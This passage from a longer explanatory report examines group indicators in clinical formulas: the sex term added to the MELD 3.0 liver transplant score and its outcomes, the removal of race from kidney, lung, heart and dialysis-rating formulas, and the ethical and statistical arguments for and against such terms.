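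MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82(137 − sodium) − 0.24(137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85(3.5 − albumin) − 1.83(3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

The first term is a group indicator that gives women 1.33 points. The other inputs are blood tests, including INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. For a patient with normal albumin, a 13% higher creatinine level would also add 1.33 points. The score uses the logarithm of creatinine, so a fixed number of points is the right kind of correction if women's levels are lower by a fixed percentage. It fits less well at the extremes. For example, patients on regular dialysis are all assigned the maximum creatinine of 3.0, so low muscle mass cannot reduce a woman's score, but she still gets the 1.33 points.

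Sex stands in for muscle mass, which hospitals do not routinely measure objectively. The score's developers also considered height, but it was so closely related to sex that a model with both did no better than a model with one, and sex had the larger and more consistent effect. The network's committee rejected a cystatin C blood test, which measures kidney function more directly, because too few hospitals offer it.

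The indicator also requires someone to decide who belongs to the group. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide for transplant programmes, leaves that decision to the programme and the patient. It suggests recording a transgender woman who takes feminising hormones as female for the score. Patients aged 12 to 17 get the 1.33 points regardless of sex, because the data showed no disparity between boys and girls.

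Before adoption, the developers tested the new score on past patients. It moved 16.7% of women into a higher score category and 0.7% into a lower one. Among the 221 women who had died, a net 33 moved up. The C-statistic for all patients rose only from 0.862 to 0.869. In the developers' simulation of the whole system, deaths on the waiting list fell from 7,850 to 7,788, or 0.8%. A separate simulation predicted equal transplant rates for women and men but no clear change in total transplants or deaths, as one would expect when the number of livers is fixed and only the order of patients changes.

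### Results since 2023

Early figures show such a transfer. Women received 1,751 liver transplants in the six months after the change, up from 1,498 in the six months before, according to *Six-Month Monitoring Report for Updated Liver Urgency Policy Shows Continued Success* from HRSA, the US agency that oversees organ allocation. Total transplants rose by only 170, so men received 83 fewer.

Three evaluations cover longer periods. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compares the year before the change with the year after. *MELD 3.0* (UPMC, 2025), a hospital system's summary of a multi-centre study, compares the same two years but leaves out patients who joined the waiting list with special priority. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compares survival on the waiting list over 180 days.

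| Measure | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years of waiting (Plasencia) | 78.7 | 92.4 | 112.0 | 108.9 |
| Deaths and removals for severe illness per 100 person-years (Plasencia) | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.6 | 17.2 |
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Survival to 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 93.2% |
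| Survival to 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved relative to men's. In Plasencia's data, their transplant rate went from 15% below men's to 3% above, though chance could explain the 3% difference. Total transplants rose by 13% over the year, so men's rate went up too. Comparing women with men is therefore more informative than comparing one year with the next.

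The evidence on deaths is weaker. In Plasencia's figures, women still died or became too sick for a transplant at a higher rate than men, and neither sex's rate changed significantly. The number of such women fell from 712 to 667, but their rate did not fall because women also spent less time waiting in total. Allison Kwong, a Stanford researcher who helped develop MELD 3.0, is quoted in Hep magazine as saying that women and men now have the same mortality on the waiting list, but Plasencia's figures do not support this.

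Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap. Their estimates of the gap fell from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, though the confidence intervals are too wide to show a real change. They also report a 16% higher risk of death for women, but that figure combines the periods before and after the new score was introduced, so it cannot show whether the score helped. They stopped following patients who left the list, so they may have missed deaths among those who had become too ill for surgery.

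The improvement in access may not last. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, analysed 60,159 patients and found that women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's before the change. Women's odds rose by 36% relative to men's when the new score began, but the gain was only 18% after three months. By September 2024, the modelled change was an odds ratio of 0.81, which would leave women worse off relative to men than before the new score. That estimate comes from the end of a fitted trend, so it is less certain than the averages for the whole year, which show women level with men or closer to them than before.

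Tanaka and colleagues also found that the difference between the sexes disappeared after adjustment for height. Small patients need small livers, of which there are fewer. In Plasencia's data, patients up to 150 cm tall had a transplant rate of 88.5 per 100 person-years after the change, compared with 117.6 for those of 176 cm or more. The 1.33 points correct an error in predicted risk, but they don't change which livers fit a small patient.

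Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women on the list would be enough to reduce deaths. The score would then do more than predict risk, because it would rank a short woman above a taller patient with the same chance of dying to make up for her having fewer livers she could use.

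## What happened when medical formulas dropped race

The liver score gained a sex term in July 2023. By then, the same transplant network had barred race from its kidney formulas, and the developers of the main lung and heart formulas were dropping it too. Each case shows how a race term had affected predictions, although some of the new formulas changed much more than race.

### Kidney function: a term that corrects a measurement

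Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres for a standard body size. A GFR below 60 usually means kidney disease, and in the United States a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Clinics therefore estimate it from creatinine, the muscle waste product that also goes into the liver score, and call the result eGFR.

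Creatinine levels depend on how much the body makes as well as on how well the kidneys work. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, so developers added a multiplier for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the first widely used equation, from 1999, raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, and a later one raised it by 16%. The 1999 justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception.

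The race multiplier adjusts an estimate of GFR made from a blood test, whereas the race term in a cancer model helps predict a future event. Researchers can therefore check the multiplier against directly measured GFR, and missed diagnoses or unequal treatment cannot distort the result.

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dl, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

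2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8, the 2009 equation gives 20.2 if he is Black and 17.4 if he is not, so he qualifies for transplant waiting time only if he is not Black. The 2021 equation gives 18.5 regardless of race, so he qualifies either way. Under the old equation, a Black man of this age reached the threshold of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.8, and a non-Black man at about 3.4. Both now reach it at about 3.6, so Black patients qualify earlier than before and non-Black patients qualify later.

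### How wrong each kidney equation is

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign where the equation overestimates kidney function. The second row shows the 2009 equation with the race multiplier deleted, as some hospitals had done. For the 2021 equation, the researchers refitted all the weights without race.

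| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, non-Black participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.9 |

The old multiplier adjusted estimates in the right direction, but by too much for these participants. Removing it lowered Black participants' estimates by 10.8, while lowering them by 3.2 would have matched the two groups. By a rough calculation, reducing the multiplier from 1.159 to about 1.11 would have achieved this.

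The refitted equation has the same gap between the groups' errors as the 2009 equation without its multiplier. Refitting only changes how the error is divided between the groups. Black people made up 31.5% of the 8,254 participants whose data produced the equation, so refitting spreads a little under a third of the old multiplier's effect across everyone. This raises all estimates by about 5%, or 3.6 at the test data's average GFR of 76, which is close to the shift in the table. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants from 0 to 100%, each group's error changed but the gap between them did not.

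These gaps are small compared with the errors for individual patients. With every creatinine equation, 10% to 15% of estimates differed from the measured GFR by more than 30%. The test also provides little evidence about transplant decisions, because only 14 of the Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. In other datasets, the size of the errors differs, and sometimes their direction does too. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* collected 23 tests of equations on Black participants. The equation underestimated GFR in nine of these tests and overestimated it in five. The equations that combined race with creatinine tended to overestimate it.

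A multiplier that stands in for something else can also be wrong in another country. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* tested the equations on 100 Brazilians, 61 of them African Brazilian, and concluded that they needed no race term. (Its table swaps the 2009 constants for men and women. The constant for men is 141, as above.)

A better measurement removes most of the problem. Cystatin C is another protein in the blood that builds up when the kidneys fail. An equation that uses it without creatinine or race had minimal error in both groups, though its individual estimates were less precise. Inker and colleagues found that the best race-free equation used both substances. More than 90% of its estimates fell within 30% of the measured GFR, and the gap between the groups was smaller than with creatinine alone. Few laboratories ran the cystatin C test often in 2021,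 so they would need to run it more to use this equation.

### Who moved across the kidney thresholds

The 2021 equation changed the disease stage of more than 5 million American adults, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*. The share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, and the share of other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

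*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* reports that, in the US Military Health System, the race-free equation raised the number of Black adults with an eGFR below 20 by 32.6% and lowered the number of non-Black adults below that level by 28.4%. It also moved 3,008 Black adults and 12,147 non-Black adults to a different CKD stage. Public discussion of the equation has mostly been about Black patients, but about four times as many non-Black adults changed stage.

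A lower eGFR can bring earlier treatment and an earlier place on the transplant list. It can also lead doctors to diagnose disease in healthy people, or to withhold drugs that are unsafe for failing kidneys. A higher eGFR has the opposite effects, so non-Black patients now face some risk of being diagnosed late or given drugs that their kidneys cannot handle. Drug dosing has changed more slowly than diagnosis. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide move to race-free eGFR for medication decisions.

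### Waiting time returned

OPTN, the US transplant network, barred race-based eGFR from its policies on 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost because the race multiplier kept their results above 20 after their GFR had fallen to that level. Priority for a kidney depends heavily on time waited, and the average wait is three to five years. The network therefore gave transplant programmes a year from 5 January 2023 to find these patients and apply to have the lost time credited.

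By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received a waiting-time correction, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), which summarizes a national study led by Rohan Khazanchi. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the credits totaled 51,061 years. The study compared trends in transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else rose by 0.6, which chance could explain. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their relative gain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people with corrections received a kidney during the study.

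L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that the policy did not harm people of other races, but the evidence does not fully support this. With a fixed number of kidneys, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for other candidates. Because the overall transplant rate was rising at the time, the rate for other candidates may have risen less than it otherwise would have, rather than fallen. Some of them would have been ahead of some Black candidates only because of the old multiplier.

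Only about a third of Black candidates got a correction. Obayemi and colleagues examined why at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network had identified 274 Black patients as possibly eligible. Of these, 109 received credit, which averaged 2.7 years and reached 21 years for one patient. Another 104 had no laboratory result on file from the right period, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list, and 9 had died.

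To qualify, a patient needed an old blood test showing an eGFR above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. People who first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis have no such test, and people who have used several clinics may have one that the transplant centre cannot find. The correction depends on the same incomplete records that weaken risk models for patients with poor access to care.

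### Lung function: a term that defines normal

In a spirometry test, a patient blows into a machine that measures the litres of air exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). The machine measures both directly, so the results need no correction. Laboratories used race in the next step, when they compared the patient with healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. A result in the lowest 5% of that group counts as abnormal.

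In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published separate reference values by race, with lower ones for Black people. Its 2022 equations, GLI Global, use a single set of values that is in effect an average across the groups. Suppose the lower limit for men of a certain age and height used to be 2.8 litres for Black men and 3.2 for White men, and is now 3.0 for both. A Black man who blows 2.9 litres would now be classed as abnormal instead of normal, and a White man who blows 3.1 as normal instead of abnormal, although neither man's lungs have changed.

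In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) recalculated the lung function test results of 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta.

| Group | Patients | Abnormal FEV1, race-specific | Abnormal FEV1, global | Abnormal FVC, race-specific | Abnormal FVC, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
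| Black | 7,034 | 37.4% | 52.1% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| White | 529 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 26.1% |
| Hispanic | 314 | 29.0% | 20.7% | 26.1% | 18.2% |

Among Black patients, 1,031 FEV1 results became abnormal and none became normal. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which doctors use to detect obstructive diseases such as asthma, hardly changed in any group. Most of the new diagnoses are of restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found the same pattern in 2,722 other Black patients, with restriction rising from 26.8% to 37.5% and obstruction staying at about 20%.

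Grady's results for total lung capacity changed even more, with the share of Black patients classed as abnormal rising from 6.7% to 40.8%, but dropping race explains only part of this. The hospital's old reference values for men dated from 1964 and came from a supposedly healthy sample with many smokers, and the laboratory lowered the limits by a further 12% for Black patients. The new GLI values for lung capacity come from White populations only, so removing the race term means comparing everyone with White people rather than with an average across groups.

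More precise lung measurements can't settle which limit is right. If healthy Black people blow less air because of harmless differences in body proportions, a shared limit labels some healthy people as ill. But if the cause is that more of them grew up with polluted air or poor nutrition, a separate limit treats the damage as normal. A better guide is how well each set of equations predicts later health. Russell and colleagues cite growing evidence that the global equations predict breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as the race-specific ones.

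*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed individual patients over time. Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal by the race-neutral equations had the same pattern of change in FEV1 as Black patients who were abnormal under both sets of equations. White patients reclassified as normal resembled White patients who were normal under both. These findings support the new classifications more directly than a count of changed results does, though they come from a single hospital system.

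An abnormal lung test result can lead to specialist care and compensation, but it can also rule out an operation or a job. Doctors use lung results to rate disability under guides from the American Medical Association. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* describes how a group of physicians and researchers successfully proposed changes to those guides that advise against using race. Under the old reference values, a Black worker with damaged lungs might not have qualified for compensation.

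### Heart risk: a term that predicts an outcome

The pooled cohort equations, which PREVENT replaced, used race to predict heart attacks and strokes. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a summary by the US health policy organisation KFF, notes that the equations gave Black patients a higher predicted risk than others with the same risk factors and may have led doctors to prescribe them more statins. The race term in the kidney formula had the opposite effect, making Black patients look healthier.

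For a 55-year-old nonsmoking man without diabetes whose total cholesterol is 213, HDL cholesterol is 50 and untreated systolic blood pressure is 120, the pooled cohort equations give a ten-year risk of about 6.1% if he is Black and 5.3% if he is White. PREVENT, which has no race term, gives about 2.8% whether he is Black or White, if his kidneys are healthy.

Most of that fall is unrelated to race, since the White man's estimate also drops by nearly half. The old equations came from studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. PREVENT uses data on about 6 million people, extends the age range from 40–75 to 30–79 and adds kidney function. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced the old equations with PREVENT in their March 2026 guidelines. Those guidelines also lowered the risk threshold for recommending statins, so a comparison of prescriptions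 before and after would mix the effects of at least three changes.

Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, an opinion piece by the physician LaShyra Nolen, suggests that the science became more accurate once race was removed. The replacement equations may well be more accurate, but modern data and new features alone could explain that. A better comparison would fit the model with and without race on one modern dataset and check the E/O ratio in each group. Coots and colleagues came closest to this, finding that the old equations underestimated Black people's risk when race was left out, but that few treatment decisions changed.

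The old race terms were also decades out of date, because a difference in risk between groups enrolled in the 1970s reflected the smoking, blood pressure treatment and living conditions of that time. PREVENT can also use a patient's zip code. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, this may recover some of the information that race used to add, as postcode did in the insurance example.

### Which patients a race term harms

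The same change can bring a group more care in one formula and less in another. The table covers the three formulas above and two from earlier sections. The third column gives the risk to Black patients if the race term is wrong or too large, and the last column gives the risk if the difference was real and the developers remove the term.

| Formula | Effect of the race term for Black patients | Risk if the term is too large | Risk if a needed term goes |
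|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Healthier kidneys | Late diagnosis and late transplant listing | Unnecessary diagnosis, withheld drugs |
| Lung function | Lower limit for a normal result | Missed disease, lost compensation | Healthy lungs labelled abnormal, lost jobs |
| Heart disease | Higher risk | Unnecessary statins | Missed statins |
| Advanced breast cancer | Higher risk | Unnecessary extra imaging | Missed extra imaging |
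| Urinary infection in children | Lower risk | Missed infections | Unnecessary catheters |

Kidney, lung and urinary infection formulas had race terms that made Black patients less likely to get care. Removing such a term gives them more tests and treatment even if the term was statistically right, and some of that extra care will be unnecessary. In the heart and breast cancer models, removing the race term gives Black patients less care. The argument that race terms deny care to Black patients applies to the first group of formulas, while the statistical case for using race is easiest to make with the second.

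The type of evidence also differs between formulas. Researchers can test the race term in the kidney formula by comparing the estimate with a direct measurement taken the same day, but for heart disease and cancer they have to wait years for the outcome, and both diagnosis and treatment can distort what they record. The lung reference values fall in between, because the measurement is exact and the disagreement is over whom to compare the patient with.

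### Judging dialysis centres

Race terms also help regulators judge healthcare providers. US Medicare publishes mortality ratings for dialysis centres. The official method, set out in the University of Michigan Kidney Epidemiology and Cost Center's *Guide to the Dialysis Facility Reports for FY 2024* (2023), gives each centre a standardized mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number a model expects for patients like the centre's own. This is the inverse of the E/O ratio, so a value above 1 counts against the centre.

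The model has included race and ethnicity among many features. In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting both on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. To see how removing them could affect ratings, a team led by Kalli Koukounas Green used 2017–2020 data to rate 6,895 centres with and without race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in November. Without the two features, 27% of the centres with the highest shares of Black patients moved into a better category. Nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients also moved up, while about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved down.

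Although Black Americans are far more likely to develop kidney failure, White patients on dialysis die at a higher rate than Black patients. *Dialysis Providers*, a chapter of national statistics, gives a mortality ratio of 1.20 for White patients in 2011, compared with 1.08 for all patients. A model that includes race therefore expects fewer deaths at a centre with many Black patients, so the centre's target is harder to meet.

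Suppose 40% of dialysis patients are Black, and that among otherwise similar patients, 15% of Black patients and 20% of others die each year. A model without race would predict an 18% annual risk of death for each of these patients. If two centres have 100 such patients each, it would predict 18 deaths a year at each centre, regardless of its racial mix.

| Centre | Black patients | Deaths | Expected with race | Ratio with race | Expected without race | Ratio without race |
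|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 17 | 15.5 | 1.10 | 18 | 0.94 |
| Second | 10 | 19 | 19.5 | 0.97 | 18 | 1.06 |

With race in the model, the first centre has more deaths than expected and the second has fewer. Without race, the first has fewer than expected and the second has more, so a doctor choosing where to refer a patient would pick the first.

In the real data, centres with more disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings when the model included race and ethnicity, and the gap almost vanished without them. If the lower death rate among Black patients has nothing to do with the quality of their centres, the model with race makes the fairer comparison, and dropping race hides centres where Black patients have a higher death rate than expected. The ratings would be harder to interpret if the adjustment for race reflected quality. For instance, if Black patients tended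 to go to worse centres, the national death rate for Black patients would include some of the resulting deaths, and so would the model's predictions.

Part of the difference may arise because fewer of the healthier Black patients leave dialysis for a transplant, so those who remain live longer on average. If so, more transplants for Black patients would raise the death rate among those still on dialysis, and Medicare could not update the term without knowing patients' race.

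It is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate future ratings. The simulation shows only that a centre's rating could improve while its care stays the same. Amal Trivedi, the study's senior author, warned that changes in data collection affect officials' ability to measure clinical performance. After race is removed from a formula, analysts can still check the formula's errors by group, but only if the records include race.

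### The state of race removal in late 2026

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, describes a continuing shift away from race-based tools across specialties and health care institutions. The shift has gone furthest for kidney and heart formulas, because a national transplant rule and a national guideline now require or recommend the race-free versions. Yet even the 2021 kidney equation has reached health systems unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), an introduction to a panel of clinicians.

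According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area agreed to drop race adjustments from four algorithms, and 721 patients there moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the switch to a race-free equation. Lung testing has been slower to change. In a New York City coalition, five of the eight institutions that had chosen to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare*. Grady's laboratory now adds a message to its reports warning doctors that new reference values may have changed a patient's result.

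Some treatment advice also still uses race. Nolen notes that the 2025 guideline on high blood pressure stopped suggesting different treatment for Black patients, but that some doctors have not changed their practice and race-based guidelines for heart failure still exist. The California Health Care Foundation says race-based tools persist because specialty societies, software vendors, clinicians and insurers each control part of the process, which makes change hard to coordinate.

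## The arguments over using group membership, and the law

Hospitals and medical societies dropped race from these formulas for ethical as well as statistical reasons. Critics and defenders of race terms often accept the same numbers but disagree about what to do about them.

### Terms that steer care away from minority patients

Vyas and colleagues object that many race terms rest on weak evidence. One example is the STONE score, which estimates how likely a patient with pain in the side is to have a kidney stone. It gives 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, as many as for blood in the urine. Its developers did not suggest why Black patients would have fewer stones, and race did not predict stones when other researchers tested the score on new patients. Another example is a calculator that lowers Black and Hispanic women's estimated chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean.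 Marital status and insurance type also predicted success in the underlying study, but the developers left them out and kept race.

The other objection is that these terms can direct care away from minority patients. The American Heart Association's heart failure score adds 3 points for patients who are not Black. It therefore rates Black patients as less likely to die in hospital, and doctors may refer fewer of them to specialists. In a heart surgery calculator, the race term works in the opposite direction. For a low-risk patient having a coronary bypass, changing the recorded race from White to Black raises the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. Both terms could reduce the treatment Black patients receive, because a high estimated risk is a reason to give more care for heart failure but a reason not to operate.

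The surgical term adds about one predicted death per 1,000 low-risk operations, which would rarely change a decision. It matters more for sicker patients. If the same term applies to a patient with an 8% risk, it raises the estimate to about 9.4%.

Whether a race term raises or lowers a patient's estimated risk can also depend on which outcome the model predicts. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's calculator for any breast cancer gives Black women a lower risk than White women whose other answers are the same, but its model of advanced cancer gives them a higher risk. A doctor who used the first calculator to plan screening could offer less screening to Black women, even though they are more likely to develop advanced cancer.

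Vyas and colleagues accept that it was defensible for the developers to add race because it correlated with the outcome. But they argue that a correlation does not justify a race term until someone has worked out what race represents. They allow that genetic differences might justify one, but consider this very unlikely because genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. If the difference in outcomes comes from racism, the term does nothing about the cause, and doctors may come to see the difference as fixed. Where the cause is uncertain, they favour whichever practice is more likely to reduce inequity. They still want researchers to record race and study how it relates to health.

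The point about genetic variation does not rule out a difference in a single gene. Vyas and colleagues describe a possible example involving a score that predicts whether a donated kidney will fail. The score rates Black donors' kidneys as riskier, which may reduce the supply for Black patients, who are more likely to receive kidneys from Black donors. Some researchers have proposed replacing race in the score with the donor's version of the APOL1 gene, so that the score would no longer rate every Black donor's kidneys as riskier when only some donors carry the risk.

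### Withholding a useful predictor

Manski concludes the opposite, that race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races. His proof that extra information cannot lower the best achievable outcome applies to each group separately, so no group loses on average when doctors use accurate estimates that include race. He also rejects the charge of inequity, arguing that a doctor who chooses the best care for every set of similar patients already treats them fairly. He argues that critics should explain why doctors may use every other characteristic they observe but not race, and why the social benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to care.

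The claim that leaving race out of a model would harm all races is too strong, because a group is harmed only if the omission changes decisions about some of its members. In the diabetes study, adding race to the model brought almost no benefit to Black and Hispanic patients.

The proof also assumes that treating one patient does not affect another. Manski considers this realistic for many non-infectious diseases, but it fails for organ transplants, where an organ given to one patient is unavailable to others.

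The argument also assumes that doctors act in each patient's interest. Suppose a Black woman wants to attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean, and would do so at any chance of success above 50%, but her hospital offers the attempt only at 65% or more. Without the race term, the calculator gives her a 75% chance. The term subtracts 0.671 from the log-odds, lowering the estimate to about 61%. It therefore keeps her from attempting the birth she wants, even if 61% is exactly right. The hospital's threshold is at fault, but removing the term would still help her. Manski accepts that researchers could study whether doctors depart from patients' interests in ways that perpetuate inequities, but he expects clear answers to be hard to get.

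### Race as a sign of racism

Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020), in *From Race-Based to Race-Conscious Medicine*, propose that doctors treat race as a marker of exposure to racism rather than biology. Manski quotes their rule that doctors should not use race "to make inferences about physiological function". On this view, a doctor who sees that Black patients do worse should look for causes such as poor housing or unequal treatment.

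The rule clearly applies to the old kidney and lung formulas, which used race to judge how well an organ worked. It is harder to apply to a model of heart disease. If racism raises the risk of heart attacks, as race-conscious medicine holds, then race will predict heart attacks, and a model without it may underestimate Black patients' risk. Manski similarly says that if race predicts risk, it is useful whether it is social or biological.

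A supporter of race-conscious medicine can reply that doctors should measure the exposures directly, because a single constant gives every Black patient the same average exposure. Direct measurement would be better where hospitals can do it. But in the diabetes survey, adding income, insurance, access to food and other features did not remove the differences by race, so a model may need many more measurements before race becomes unnecessary.

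### Equal chances for equally ill patients

Equality of opportunity is the principle that people with the same need should have the same chance of care, whatever their group. Computer scientists usually translate it into equal sensitivity, meaning that a model misses the same share of ill people in every group. The health economist Anirban Basu has argued that what the principle requires depends on the kind of clinical algorithm.

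A group indicator raises sensitivity in the group whose estimates go up and lowers it in the group whose estimates go down, so it narrows the gap in sensitivity only if the model was missing more cases in the first group. In the Boston model of hospital admissions, adding race widened the gap between White and Black patients from 11 to 22 percentage points. By this standard, that model should leave race out. The diabetes model that missed more cases among people who had delayed care should include the access indicator, because it slightly raised their sensitivity.

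Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that equal sensitivity is a poor goal where groups differ in risk. With race in their diabetes model and a single threshold of 1.5%, screening would miss 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. The gap exists because more White patients with diabetes have a low predicted risk. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both figures 0.7%, but they would harm some patients in both groups, as equal screening rates would.

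### What racialised care might cost

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish two reasons for banning race from a model. Some people think basing a decision on someone's racial group is wrong in itself, however much it improves accuracy. Others judge a ban by its results, and weigh any improvement in decisions against the harm of using race. Using race could reinforce beliefs in inborn racial differences and affect patients who already distrust the health system.

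Nobody has measured this harm well, but we can estimate from the decision studies roughly how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of adding race. Adding race to the statin model raised its net benefit by only about 0.5%. That gain would disappear if the use of race led one in 200 of the people who should take a statin to refuse it, assuming they would have benefited as much as the average user. The equivalent figure is about one in 90 for lung cancer scans and one in 23 for breast cancer drugs. Gains this small could easily be lost, although patients might also lose trust if they learned that a race-free model underestimated their group's risk.

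Manski knew of no research on how many Americans object to the use of race in risk assessment. He suggests that some who dislike it would accept it if it improved health enough. He finds the fear of misuse understandable, given the country's history, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let that fear stop work on more accurate predictions.

Surveys could help settle such trade-offs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans about a hypothetical city that offers free rides to people with court dates. Black residents live farther from the court, so their rides cost more. Giving about 30% of the rides to Black residents gets 730 more people to court, while giving them half gets 710 more. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient option. The poll was small and asked about distributing a benefit rather than using race in a risk model. A similar poll could ask patients how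 much accuracy they would give up to keep race out of their care.

### Categories that do not fit

Some objections concern the categories themselves. When Vyas and colleagues wrote in 2020, US researchers typically used the government's list of five races and two ethnicities. Categories this broad can hide large differences. Suppose a model without group membership predicts a 6% risk for everyone, which is correct for people outside a category, and the category consists of two equally large subgroups. If the subgroups' risks are 12% and 9%, adding an indicator for the category gives both a prediction of 10.5%, which is closer to the truth for each than 6%. If their risks are 15% and 6%, the indicator still gives both 10.5%, but the second subgroup's prediction was already correct without it. Researchers cannot tell which case applies from records that contain only the broad category.

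Recording errors weaken the indicator and harm the people whose records are wrong. Suppose the real risk is 6% in group A and 10% in group B, the groups are the same size, and clinics record a tenth of each group as belonging to the other. A model with the indicator then predicts 6.4% for people recorded as A and 9.6% for those recorded as B. A member of B recorded as A gets an estimate 3.6 points too low, compared with 2 points too low if the model ignored group. Clinics record race in different ways and often make mistakes, so an indicator that works in a survey where people describe themselves may do less well in a hospital.

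People of mixed ancestry fit none of the categories well. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a doctor should apply both corrections in the caesarean calculator to a woman from the Dominican Republic who is Black and Hispanic. Either correction alone would lower a 75% chance of success to about 61%, and both together would lower it to about 44%. Guidelines do not specify which calculation is right. The urinary infection calculator counted children as Black if they were "fully or partially" Black, while the US version of a common fracture calculator has no estimates for multiracial patients. One remedy is to give these patients the race-unaware prediction, though it may also be wrong for them.

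Patients may not want to answer questions about race. A clinic can make the question optional, but the model needs an estimate for people who decline, who may differ from other patients in ways unrelated to race. Asking can also give patients a reason to answer strategically. Under the old kidney equation, a Black patient recorded as non-Black could join the transplant list sooner.

Finally, other features can reveal the group, as postcode did in the insurance example, so a model's predictions can still depend on race after race is removed as an input. Vyas and colleagues point to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending without using race directly but gives Black defendants higher scores through factors that correlate with race.

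Most of these objections apply to other group indicators too, but not equally.

| Objection | Race | Sex | Low access to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category covers very different people | Yes | Yes, but usually less | Yes, from one delayed visit to years without care |
| Records are missing or wrong | Often recorded, with errors | Usually recorded correctly | Rarely recorded, and can change every year |
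| Some people fit no category | People of mixed ancestry | Some transgender and intersex patients | Few, if the question is about specific events |
| Patients may object to the question | Yes | Less often | Some may not want to discuss money |
| Other features reveal the group | Partly, such as postcode | Often, such as hormone tests | Partly, such as gaps in the record |
| The term may suggest an inborn difference | Yes, usually without evidence | Yes, sometimes correctly | No |

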